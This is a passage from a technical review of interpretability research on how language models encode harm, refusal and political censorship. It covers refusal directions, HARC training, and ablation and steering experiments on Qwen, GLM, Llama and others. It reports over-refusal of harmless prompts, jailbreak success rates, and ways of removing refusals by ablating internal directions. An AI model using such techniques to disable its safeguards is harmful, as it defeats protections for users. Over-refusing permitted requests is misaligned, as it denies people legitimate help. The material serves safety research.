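Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping only the harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and draw little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

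The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal was −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment measured refusal using a reading from inside the model. In a separate behavioural test, OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions, and only part of that can be the harm signal.

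Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on much more than the harm direction. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Two models can evidently encode similar moral information but use different parts of it to decide whether to refuse.

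Fine-tuning can also separate a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its refusal. Zhao and colleagues examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions and found that the fine-tuning had minimal impact on the internal harmfulness signal. This is hard to explain if judging a request harmful and refusing it are the same thing inside the model.

Models probably do not represent harmfulness along a single direction. In their forum summary, Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of Olmo 3 7B on the same forum, found that the directions for different kinds of harm did not converge on one, although they occupied a shared space with some structure. A direction averaged over all harmful requests may therefore represent some kinds of harm poorly.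 According to the Olmo study, such directions can also score well by picking up superficial wording, so some of the variation between categories may come from vocabulary.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

The single refusal direction has needed revision as well. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also found whole cones of such directions. If b₁ and b₂ are two perpendicular directions at the edges of a cone, every combination

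r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or positive and not both zero

also controls refusal. The 2024 result therefore identified one direction that was enough to change the behaviour, and there are infinitely many others. Wollschläger and colleagues found theirs by searching for directions with the desired effect on the output, however. As Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed, a search of that kind can succeed through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

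Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A user may leave out essential information, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as human by asking what it had for breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

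In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy formed one group, and those for missing information or missing abilities formed another. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are fairly consistent, but they compared only categories of harm, so the two findings are compatible.

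Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. Their test set had 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that each model refused half of each group before steering. In Gemma, steering raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% on prompts it should refuse and to between 93% and 100% on prompts it should answer, depending on the direction. Most directions had similar effects in Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat, although the direction for incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

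At these strengths the models refused nearly everything, so the directions' effects could hardly have differed. The results at lower strengths are more informative. Joad and colleagues report that the directions for non-safety refusals approached the maximum refusal rate more gradually, but with the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The directions differed mainly in how they made the model word its refusals, which a count of refusals would have missed. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not a person. The direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and several of the safety directions made it warn about harm or illegality.

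A shared component would explain how such different directions can have the same overall effect. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part s and a part specific to one category:

d₁ = s + t₁ and d₂ = s + t₂

If s, t₁ and t₂ are perpendicular and each has length 1, the dot product of d₁ and d₂ is 1 and both have length √2. Their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues observed. Steering along d₁ or d₂ adds the same push towards refusal, but a different style. When Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, they found a small core that many kinds of refusal shared, along with features specific to one or a few kinds.

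Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on prompts that were incomplete, impossible to answer, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as a person. Those refusals must therefore depend partly on something other than the shared part.

### Training the two signals to rise together

If a model can register harm without refusing, developers might try to tie the two together. Chua and colleagues proposed a way to do this in July 2026. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the harm direction at the end of the instruction, p(harm), and with the refusal direction at a later token of the prompt, p(refusal). For a harmful prompt, training reduces this penalty:

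penalty = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

Here m is the target level for both signals. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is positive whenever either signal is above zero. HARC applies the same kind of penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because Chua and colleagues found that a harm signal often appeared while a model wrote harmful text, even when the signal had been weak in the prompt. HARC also trains the model on the text of refusals and penalises changes to its answers to harmless prompts.

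HARC was compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts and refusals. The attack figures are averages over four types of jailbreak, and the other figures come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Successful attacks | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
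| Qwen2.5-7B | Successful attacks | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless prompts refused | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 81% of HARC's reduction in successful attacks on Llama, and 75% on Qwen. HARC's bigger advantage was that it didn't make the models refuse more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Ordinary fine-tuning lacked both HARC's coupling and its penalty for changing harmless answers, so this comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from coupling.

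The formula doesn't directly couple the signals, either. If m is 0.5 and p(refusal) is 0.1, the second term is 0.4 whether p(harm) is 0.6 or 0.1, so training pushes the refusal signal up equally hard. The model could learn to raise both signals in response to some third feature, such as phrasing common in the training prompts, without making refusal depend on harm. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers, but that would also happen if both signals responded to the same third feature.

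One result does suggest that the existing harm signal matters. HARC was least effective against a type of attack whose prompts produced little harm or refusal signal in the original models. The attack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies recognition the model already has, so it has little to amplify when a prompt registers as harmless. They did not test HARC against attackers who design their prompts with it in mind.

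HARC's results so far show that training a model to raise both signals on harmful prompts and lower both on harmless ones can make its refusals more reliable and more selective. To show that the harm signal now causes the model to refuse, an experimenter would have to change only that signal, before and after training, and measure how often the model refuses. If HARC has created a causal link, the same change should affect refusals more after training than before.

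## A learned policy between concept and answer: the evidence from political censorship

HARC tries to train a link between registering harm and refusing. Frank's work on political censorship makes a broader claim, that post-training has already taught chat models a policy that decides what an encoded concept does to the answer. Such a policy is a conditional mapping:

P(kind of answer | c, x)

Here c is the encoded concept, such as how politically sensitive a question is, and x is anything else the answer depends on, such as the language of the question. The mapping gives probabilities because a model may refuse a question one time and deflect it the next.

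An experimenter can test whether a model uses the concept by changing c and keeping x fixed. To show that a policy adds something to the concept, the experimenter has to change x and keep c fixed. For example, if c is 3 for both the English and the Chinese version of a question, but the model refuses the Chinese version 40% of the time and never refuses the English one, then the concept alone doesn't determine the answer.

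### Why Chinese models make a good test

Outsiders know roughly which topics Chinese developers have to control, and they can check the facts for themselves. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes the test a provider must pass before launching a model to the public. The provider submits 2,000 questions. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within official limits, and may wrongly refuse at most 5% of the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would fail, so the rules push developers towards a policy that depends on the topic.

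Researchers also did not create this censorship in order to study it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies of dishonesty mostly used models that researchers had trained to lie or conceal information, and that this trained dishonesty may not resemble dishonesty that occurs naturally.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in ability or in what customers want can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the gap.

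### The argument in four steps

Frank published the argument in March 2026. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The models encode the political topic alike.
2. They answer the same questions differently.
3. Intervening on the direction for the topic changes the answers.
4. So a separate, learned policy lies between the concept and the answer.

Frank presents this as a descriptive framework and accepts that a different internal organisation could produce the same observations. Each of the three premises is weaker than it looks, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were all true.

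### Different answers to the same questions

The second premise has the most direct support. Frank gave four models accusatory and provocative questions in Chinese on eight sensitive topics, and human reviewers labelled the replies. A reply could receive more than one label.

| Model | Accurate | Party propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
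| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

These percentages come from 32 replies per model, but there were only 16 Chinese questions. The reviewers seem to have labelled two of each model's replies to each question, one from the unmodified model and one after Frank ablated an unrelated direction. Frank reports 29 propaganda replies out of 64 in each of those conditions, which makes 58 in total, and the table's percentages also work out to 58 replies.

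Even with only 16 questions, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B is far too large to be due to chance. The other two patterns are less distinct. DeepSeek's replies were also mostly propaganda, with more factual errors than Qwen's. Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions, but the reviewers agreed less on evasion than on any other label. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.40 for evasion, compared with 0.79 for propaganda and 1.0 for refusal.

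A difference between two models could also come from their size, training text or knowledge rather than from policy. A small model like Phi-4-mini may evade these questions because it knows little about the events or has trouble discussing them in Chinese.

### Equal probe scores, unequal encodings

The first premise relies on the held-out probe scores, which were between 93.8% and 99% for these four models when each topic counted equally. A follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), interprets these scores as showing only that a linear probe can read the topic in each model, not that the models share a direction, a geometry or a code.

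The difference matters because a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a model encodes a concept. Suppose that in one model every sensitive question has the value 1 along some direction and every ordinary question has the value 0, while in a second model the values are 10 and 0. A probe can classify the questions perfectly in both. But if both models refuse whenever the value is above 5, only the second will refuse the sensitive questions. The models behave differently because their encodings differ, even though their probe scores and policies are the same.

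The probes also used different questions from the 16 Chinese ones on which Frank compared the models' answers, and Frank gives no probe scores for those 16. Some of the four models may therefore have encoded those questions as more sensitive than others did.

### What ablating the topic can show

Even if the third premise held without exception, it would not show that there is a separate policy. Suppose the model that refuses at values above 5 receives a question with the value 8. Ablating the direction changes the value to 0, and the model answers. This shows that the model uses the encoding, but the result would be the same if the concept triggered refusal directly and nothing else influenced it.

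Under Frank's own, stricter definition, an experimenter can infer routing when an intervention changes the model's response but leaves detection of the concept intact. Ablating the topic direction cannot meet this standard because it alters what the probe detects. A suitable intervention would leave the concept readable and change how later layers respond to it. Frank treats this as a prediction for future work to test.

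The measured effects were also small. Frank ablated the political direction in several models and concludes that this removed the censorship and produced accurate answers in three out of four. Human reviewers labelled 32 answers in each condition:

| Label | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
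| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Made up | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Ablating the political direction produced two more accurate answers and two fewer evasive ones. If the answers were independent and about half of them accurate, two groups of 32 would typically differ by about four by chance. The number of accurate or partly factual answers also rose from 20 before any intervention to 24 with the political direction ablated and 25 with the safety direction ablated, so the panel gives no evidence that the political direction plays a special role. Each model has at most about 11 answers per condition, and Frank pools the models in this table, so readers can't check the claim about three out of four.

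Frank also reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in all five models tested, while ablating a sentiment, formality or random direction had little effect. But most of the models refused few questions even without intervention. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 2 of 48, and the largest change from any control direction was also two, so at least one control either eliminated the refusals or doubled them. In Phi-4-mini, one control raised the number of refusals from 3 to 7.

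### Removing a concept or reversing it

The strengths Frank used on Qwen3-8B are also a problem. Only a strength of 1 removes the component, but Frank tried 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, which multiply it by −1, −4, −7, −11 and −19. All of these push the hidden state towards the ordinary questions, and all but the first push it much further to that side than it originally was on the sensitive side.

At a strength of 2, which exactly reverses the component, most refusals persisted, so removing the component would probably not have stopped them either. The refusals disappeared at a strength of 8, and at 20 the answers began to lose coherence. Qwen3-8B seems to require a strong "not sensitive" signal to answer, which is different from requiring a "sensitive" signal to refuse.

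Frank had chosen the ablation strength partly using the same Tiananmen questions that were used to measure the effect. An appendix reports a test on held-out questions, meant to correct this. The model refused none of these questions before the ablation, so the test can't confirm that ablation eliminates refusals. After ablation at a strength of 2, the model still refused none at most layers, but it refused one of eight broader questions at each of two layers.

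The effect also depends on which questions define the direction. A direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone reduced refusals of those questions from about 100% to zero. A direction computed from all eight topics lowered refusals on a broader set of questions only from 23.6% to about 18%. This suggests that the first direction represented something specific to Tiananmen, and that a general concept of political sensitivity has much less influence on refusal.

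The follow-up paper gives better evidence that Qwen3-8B uses this information. Frank steered the model by different amounts and found that refusals of eight Tiananmen questions fell steadily from 100% to zero, which makes general damage a less likely cause. An automatic classifier counted the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on about 97% of this model's answers.

The result is narrow, because without steering in the same experiment, Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 political questions, and 8 of the 9 were about Tiananmen. Its refusals evidently depend on more than whether a question is politically sensitive. The policy may single out Tiananmen, or the model may encode Tiananmen as far more sensitive than the other 14 categories.

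### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

After the ablation, Qwen3-8B described the wrong events, which Frank did not see in the other models. For example, it described Pearl Harbor in answers about Tiananmen, and Waterloo in answers about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when the Chinese government invited criticism. Frank concludes that in this model the direction for political sensitivity is entangled with factual knowledge, so removing the direction also removes the knowledge.

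According to the paper's text, 72% of the 96 answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date. The table lists 39% with wrong events and 20% with wrong dates, which add up to 59%. The 72% probably also includes the 14% that lost the topic altogether, since adding them brings the total to about 72%, allowing for rounding. A further 19% were incoherent, and only 1% were accurate. The answers come from the whole range of strengths, including those at which the model was starting to break down.

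The strengths suggest a simpler explanation than entanglement. The sensitive questions were all about China and the controls were not, so reversing the component pushes the hidden state strongly towards "this is about somewhere else". A model in that state might well write about Pearl Harbor or Waterloo. Repeating the experiment at a strength of 1, which removes the component without reversing it, would help to decide between the two explanations. If the wrong events disappeared, overshooting caused them, but if they remained, the direction probably carries facts the model needs.

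A comparison with unmodified Qwen3-8B would also help, because Chinese models make things up even without intervention. Casademunt and colleagues report that Qwen3 models frequently produce falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. One model that Pan and Xu tested described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Frank's table for Qwen3-8B has no column for answers without ablation. It includes answers after ablation of the safety direction, and none of those named a wrong event, so the substitutions seem to depend on the political direction, not just on the model's tendency to make things up.

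### Directions that do not transfer

Frank also argues that each developer's training produces its own policy, because a direction from one model doesn't work in another. The only evidence is one test, in which Frank took the political direction from Qwen3-8B and ablated it in GLM-4-9B, whose vectors also have 4,096 numbers. GLM-4 refused 4 of 48 questions instead of 5. The cosine between the two models' political directions was 0.004, smaller than the roughly 0.016 typical of unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions.

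One would expect this outcome even if the two models followed exactly the same policy, because training doesn't force separately trained models to store a concept in the same coordinates. Suppose a model stores political sensitivity in the first number of its hidden state and tone in the second. Swapping the two numbers everywhere and adjusting the weights to match would produce a new model that gives the same answer to every question. But its direction for sensitivity would be (0,1) instead of (1,0), so the cosine between the two directions would be zero. A fair test would first require finding how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's.

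Models with a common ancestor would make a better comparison, because they start from the same coordinates. One candidate is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek made by further training a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Testing transfer within a single model avoids the problem. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computes a refusal direction from English prompts and tests whether it still affects the same model when the prompts are in other languages. A failure there would be evidence about the policy, whereas a failure between Qwen and GLM could be due to their different coordinates.

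### Political and safety directions

If censorship and safety refusals shared one mechanism, the directions for political sensitivity and for harmful requests might overlap. Frank first compared the two using eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to define the harmful-request direction. Some of the results changed completely when Frank repeated the comparison with 120 pairs.

| Model | Cosine from 8 pairs | Cosine from 120 pairs |
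|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, middle layers | 0.14 to 0.45 | at most 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B, layer 6 | −0.11 | 0.93 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 |

With the larger set, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B. GLM-4 was the exception, with a cosine of 0.93. When Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of political questions, GLM-4's cosine fell to 0.16, and the confidence interval included zero.

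Frank attributes the early errors to noise and recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs. Random noise can't easily explain a false cosine of 0.83, however. Suppose an estimated direction consists of a true part of length s and a random part of length e, perpendicular both to the true part and to the direction it is compared with. Then

measured cosine = true cosine × s / √(s² + e²)

With s = 3 and e = 4, this kind of noise shrinks a true cosine of 0.9 to 0.54 and leaves a true cosine of 0 unchanged, so it makes a real overlap look smaller but doesn't create a false one.

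Frank's own check supports this. Random groups of eight drawn from the larger set gave cosines for Yi within a range only 0.10 wide, so a random draw would be very unlikely to give 0.83. The original eight pairs must have differed in kind from the later ones. For example, the harmful prompts may have been longer than the harmless ones, and the political questions longer than their controls, in which case both directions would have picked up length. More pairs help only if they are also more varied, and the change in GLM-4's cosine shows that the same applies to the political questions.

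Even a reliable cosine near zero wouldn't show that the two policies work independently, since later layers can connect perpendicular directions, as with harm and refusal in the previous section. Frank suspects such a connection in Qwen3-8B, because ablating its safety direction reportedly removes political censorship even though the cosine is only about 0.05. The labelled answers don't support that report very well, since after the ablation Qwen3-8B still refused 35% of the political questions and gave evasive answers to another 23%.

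### A model that encodes the topic and rarely refuses

Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is Frank's clearest example of a model that encodes political topics but has no policy of censoring them. Probes could detect the topic in Yi's hidden states, but Yi refused none of the political questions in English and only 6.2% of them in Chinese. Frank infers that post-training never gave Yi a policy for acting on the topic.

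Refusals are not the right evidence for this claim, because Qwen2.5-7B also refused only one of the Chinese questions by the same automatic count, yet the human reviewers labelled 94% of its replies as propaganda. Frank reports no score for how far Yi's answers favoured the party's version of events, and excluded Yi from the main results because of problems with its data. Yi may answer plainly or reframe the questions as Qwen2.5-7B does.

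GLM-4-9B is better evidence that encoding a censored topic is not enough to make a model censor it. A probe could read the topic from its hidden states too, but 88% of its Chinese answers were accurate and none were propaganda. Answering such questions plainly is also a policy, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks one. GLM-4 departed from that policy in the other 12% of its replies, which were refusals.

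### The same question in another language

Asking one model the same question in two languages avoids most of these difficulties. The weights are the same, so differences between developers can't explain a difference in the answers. The experimenter also doesn't have to alter the hidden state.

GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's political questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The next table gives the number of refusals for eight models and an AI judge's rating of the Chinese answers that weren't refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure party talking points). The judge tended to rate answers as politically framed when human reviewers did not.

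| Model | Refused in English (of 32) | Refused in Chinese (of 16) | Rating of Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0 | 3 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0 | 3 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

The English set has questions at four levels of provocation, but the Chinese set has only the strongest two. Frank reports that Qwen3-8B's refusal rate doubles in Chinese, from 12.5% to 25%, but the model refused four questions in each language. If all four English refusals were of questions at those two levels, the refusal rate for comparable questions was the same in both languages.

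This can't explain the results for GLM-Z1, which refused nothing in English at any level. But there were only three refusals, and if language made no difference, three changed answers would all change in the same direction one time in four. A second table in the paper gives four refusals for GLM-Z1. The automatic count also found three refusals by Phi-4-mini where the human reviewers found none, so it may have counted some evasive answers as refusals.

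Frank argues that Phi-4-mini refuses only provocatively worded questions, as one would expect from a safety policy, whereas Chinese models refuse even neutral questions about Tiananmen. But by the automatic count, Phi-4-mini refused only in Chinese, and the Chinese set contained no neutral questions, so the pattern may only reflect which questions Frank asked. Phi-4-mini is an American model, so its results also show that a model can refuse more often in Chinese than in English without having been trained to censor. Pan and Xu likewise found more refusals in Chinese than in English for every model they compared, although this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese models and the others.

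Larger experiments have since found a strong effect of language on what the models write when they do answer. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, first in English and then in machine-translated Mandarin, and analysed Taiwan separately. Most of the questions had nothing to do with China. Asked in English how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 nevertheless soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. An AI judge recorded how often Chinese official positions displaced a substantial part of the answer. On the ten most affected topics, the results were:

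| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

For GLM-5, ten topics and 36 countries make 360 questions, and the number of displaced answers rose from about 30 to more than 220. This rise is far too large to be chance, and a lack of knowledge can't easily explain it. GLM-5 answered most of these questions properly in English, and a model that only lacked facts in Mandarin would be unlikely to recite party slogans about Australia.

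The experiment also varied the country while keeping the question and the language the same. Qwen 3.5 normally gave an ordinary answer to a question about a country's national cuisine, but its answer for Taiwan began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The topic of food can't have triggered this, so the response must depend on the combination of subject and place.

CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards questions to various hosting companies. Some hosts may add hidden instructions or run modified versions, and a host could have changed something in the almost four weeks between the English questions and the later Mandarin ones. CEIAS also asked each model each question only once per language. Its results describe the models as users encounter them, while Frank's come from weights run locally. For DeepSeek-R1, at least, the censorship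 seems to come from the weights themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its outputs, which a host's filter would not explain.

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared answers by Kimi K2 Thinking with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. If it repeated party positions in Chinese merely because it was less capable outside English, it should have repeated them in Spanish and Arabic too.

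A model's answers can still differ between languages because of the text it learned from, without any deliberate training to censor. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models from several regions to describe 3,991 political figures. They found that how favourably the models portrayed these figures varied with the language of the prompt as well as with the developer's region. Comparing languages therefore provides good evidence that how a model answers a question depends on context, but much weaker evidence about how the model came to answer that way.

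It also leaves open where the difference arises. GLM-Z1 may encode a Tiananmen question as equally sensitive in both languages but respond differently in Chinese. Or it may apply the same rule in both languages but encode the question as more sensitive in Chinese. If it refused above a threshold of 5, for example, a value of 3 in English would lead to an answer and a value of 7 in Chinese to a refusal. A conference abstract of *How Alignment Routes* reports that the amount of steering needed to change a model's policy varies with the input language. This fits either explanation, because even under a single rule, a question encoded further from the threshold needs more steering to cross it.

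An activation swap could test whether GLM-Z1 answers differently in Chinese and English because it encodes political sensitivity differently or because its later layers respond differently to the same encoding. The experimenter would ask the same question in both languages and replace the political sensitivity component in the Chinese run with the one from the English run. If the model still refused, that would point to the later layers, whereas an answer would point to the encoding. The test requires a direction that represents sensitivity in both languages, and a positive control to show that swapping along it can change an answer.

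## Where in the network the policy is carried out

If later layers turn an encoded topic into a refusal, particular attention heads or MLPs must do this. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, first posted in April 2026) proposes a three-stage circuit. In Qwen3-8B, the hidden state encodes the political topic by layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17, the trigger, reads this information and adds a vector to the residual stream. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, respond to that vector by pushing the answer towards refusal.

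The heads' attention patterns fit this account. On a sensitive question, the trigger head attends mostly to the sensitive word, but on a control question with the same grammar it attends to punctuation. The amplifier heads attend to formatting tokens, so they probably get the topic from the output of earlier heads.

The signal at layer 16 also seems to reflect more than a place name. In a set of 17 prompts, the signal for the same keyword varied with context. It was weak for tourism in Tiananmen Square and strong for the events of 1989. Seventeen prompts are too few to establish whether the direction represents political sensitivity or just China, but Frank's first paper had no prompts of this kind.

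### Direct logit attribution

Because the final hidden state is a sum of the components' contributions, an experimenter can calculate how much each component adds to a token's score. This is called direct logit attribution. To measure a component's push towards refusal, Frank calculates

DLA(c) = x_c · (average of u_r − u_a)

Here x_c is what component c adds at the last token of the prompt, after the model's final rescaling. The average is over the stored vectors u_r of typical refusal tokens, and u_a is the stored vector for the first meaningful token of the model's answer to the matched control question. Frank then subtracts the component's value on the control question from its value on the sensitive one.

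The formula counts only what a component contributes directly to the output, so it misses any effect a head has through later heads. Suppose each unit of the second number in a hidden state adds 1 to the refusal score, and the first number has no direct effect on any score. A trigger head adds (1,0) to the hidden state. A later head multiplies the first number by 3 and adds the result to the second, so it contributes (0,3). The attribution is 0 for the trigger head and 3 for the later head. But removing the trigger head would lower the refusal score by 3, because the later head would then add nothing.

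Direct logit attribution can also credit a head that does nothing useful. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a small model in which later heads erased about 91% of one early head's output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". The credit stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the sentence. They recommend combining the method with activation swaps.

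### Finding the trigger in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,152. Frank narrowed these down in three steps, using 24 matched pairs of political and control questions. He later repeated the main tests on 120 pairs.

| Test | Where the strongest heads are | Rank of head 17 in layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Layers 28 to 35 | Below 150th of 1,152 |
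| Changing the political component of a head's output | Layers 22 and 23 | 6th |
| Swapping a head's activation | Layer 17 | 1st of 10 |

In the second test, Frank altered the political direction in one head's output at a time, using a strength of 5, which reverses and enlarges the signal instead of removing it. Frank then ran the swap test on the ten heads with the largest effects.

For the swaps, Frank recorded the start of the model's answer to each control question and measured how unlikely that text was after each prompt. Let L be the average of −log(probability) per token, so that a higher L means a less likely answer. The gap is L after the sensitive question minus L after the control question. Then:

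necessity = fall in L after the sensitive question when the head's activation comes from the control run / gap

sufficiency = rise in L after the control question when the head's activation comes from the sensitive run / gap

A head that passes both the necessity and sufficiency tests is a candidate trigger, and one that passes only the necessity test is a candidate amplifier. Head 17 in layer 17 had the highest combined score, with a necessity of 1.1% and a sufficiency of 0.3%.

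Suppose L is 1 after the control question and 6 after the sensitive one. The gap of 5 is about what Frank's published test statistic implies. A necessity of 1.1% lowers L from 6 to 5.945, which makes each token of the control answer about 6% more likely. A sufficiency of 0.3% raises L from 1 to 1.015.

These effects are tiny but not noise. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the effects for whole pairs 10,000 times, and none of the ten heads reached the trigger's combined score in any of these trials. However, the test covers only those ten heads. Frank never swapped the head in layer 31 that a separate screening method ranked first.

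### Does the swap measure refusal?

The effects may not measure refusal, which matters more than their size. One of Frank's pairs is "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" The swap test measures whether an activation from the Berlin run makes the Berlin answer more likely after the Tiananmen question. A head that only carried the name of the place could pass this test and its reverse without contributing to refusal.

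Direct logit attribution has a similar weakness, because it subtracts the score of the control answer's first token. If that token is "Berlin", a head that copies place names gets a lower attribution on the control question. The difference between the two questions then counts as a push towards refusal.

Qwen3-8B also refused very few of the 120 political questions, so for most pairs there was no refusal to trigger. The average effect over all pairs could reflect how the model handles China, sensitive topics or just the subject of the question. A better test would use only questions that the model normally refuses and measure how the swap changes the probability of a refusal.

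The same flaw may make the trigger look weaker than it is. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in subject, since text about Berlin is a poor answer to a question about Tiananmen. If refusal accounts for only a small part of the gap, the trigger's 1.1% of the whole gap could be a much larger share of that part.

Still, a sufficiency of 0.3% is hard to reconcile with a trigger that everything depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that if inserting some activations is enough to restore a behaviour, those activations form a cross-section of the circuit, meaning all the relevant information passes through them. By Frank's measure, almost all of that information bypasses the trigger.

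### Silencing the trigger

When Frank set the trigger's output to zero, the direct push towards refusal from five of six selected later heads fell by 5% to 26%, while the sixth shifted by about 10% towards refusal. This is evidence that the trigger drives the later heads.

The effect is smaller than the percentages suggest. The 26% fall was in a head that contributed only about 0.02 to the difference in logits. The six changes add up to about −0.04, which would lower the odds of a refusal token against the answer token by about 4%. According to Frank, the trigger and amplifiers together supply less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal. The amplifiers may have a larger effect through the heads in layers 28 to 35, which push hardest, but the published results on silencing the trigger don't include those heads.

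Silencing any head disturbs the model, so Frank compared the trigger with ten random heads at similar depths, using 20 pairs. Silencing the trigger weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for the random heads and 7.7% for the most disruptive of them. With ten controls, a head with no special role would still have the largest effect one time in eleven. An early version of the paper gives these percentages in its discussion of Phi-4-mini, but the October 2026 revision attributes them to Qwen3-8B.

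An output of exactly zero may also be unlike anything the head normally produces. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, warns that zeroing always takes activations outside their normal range.

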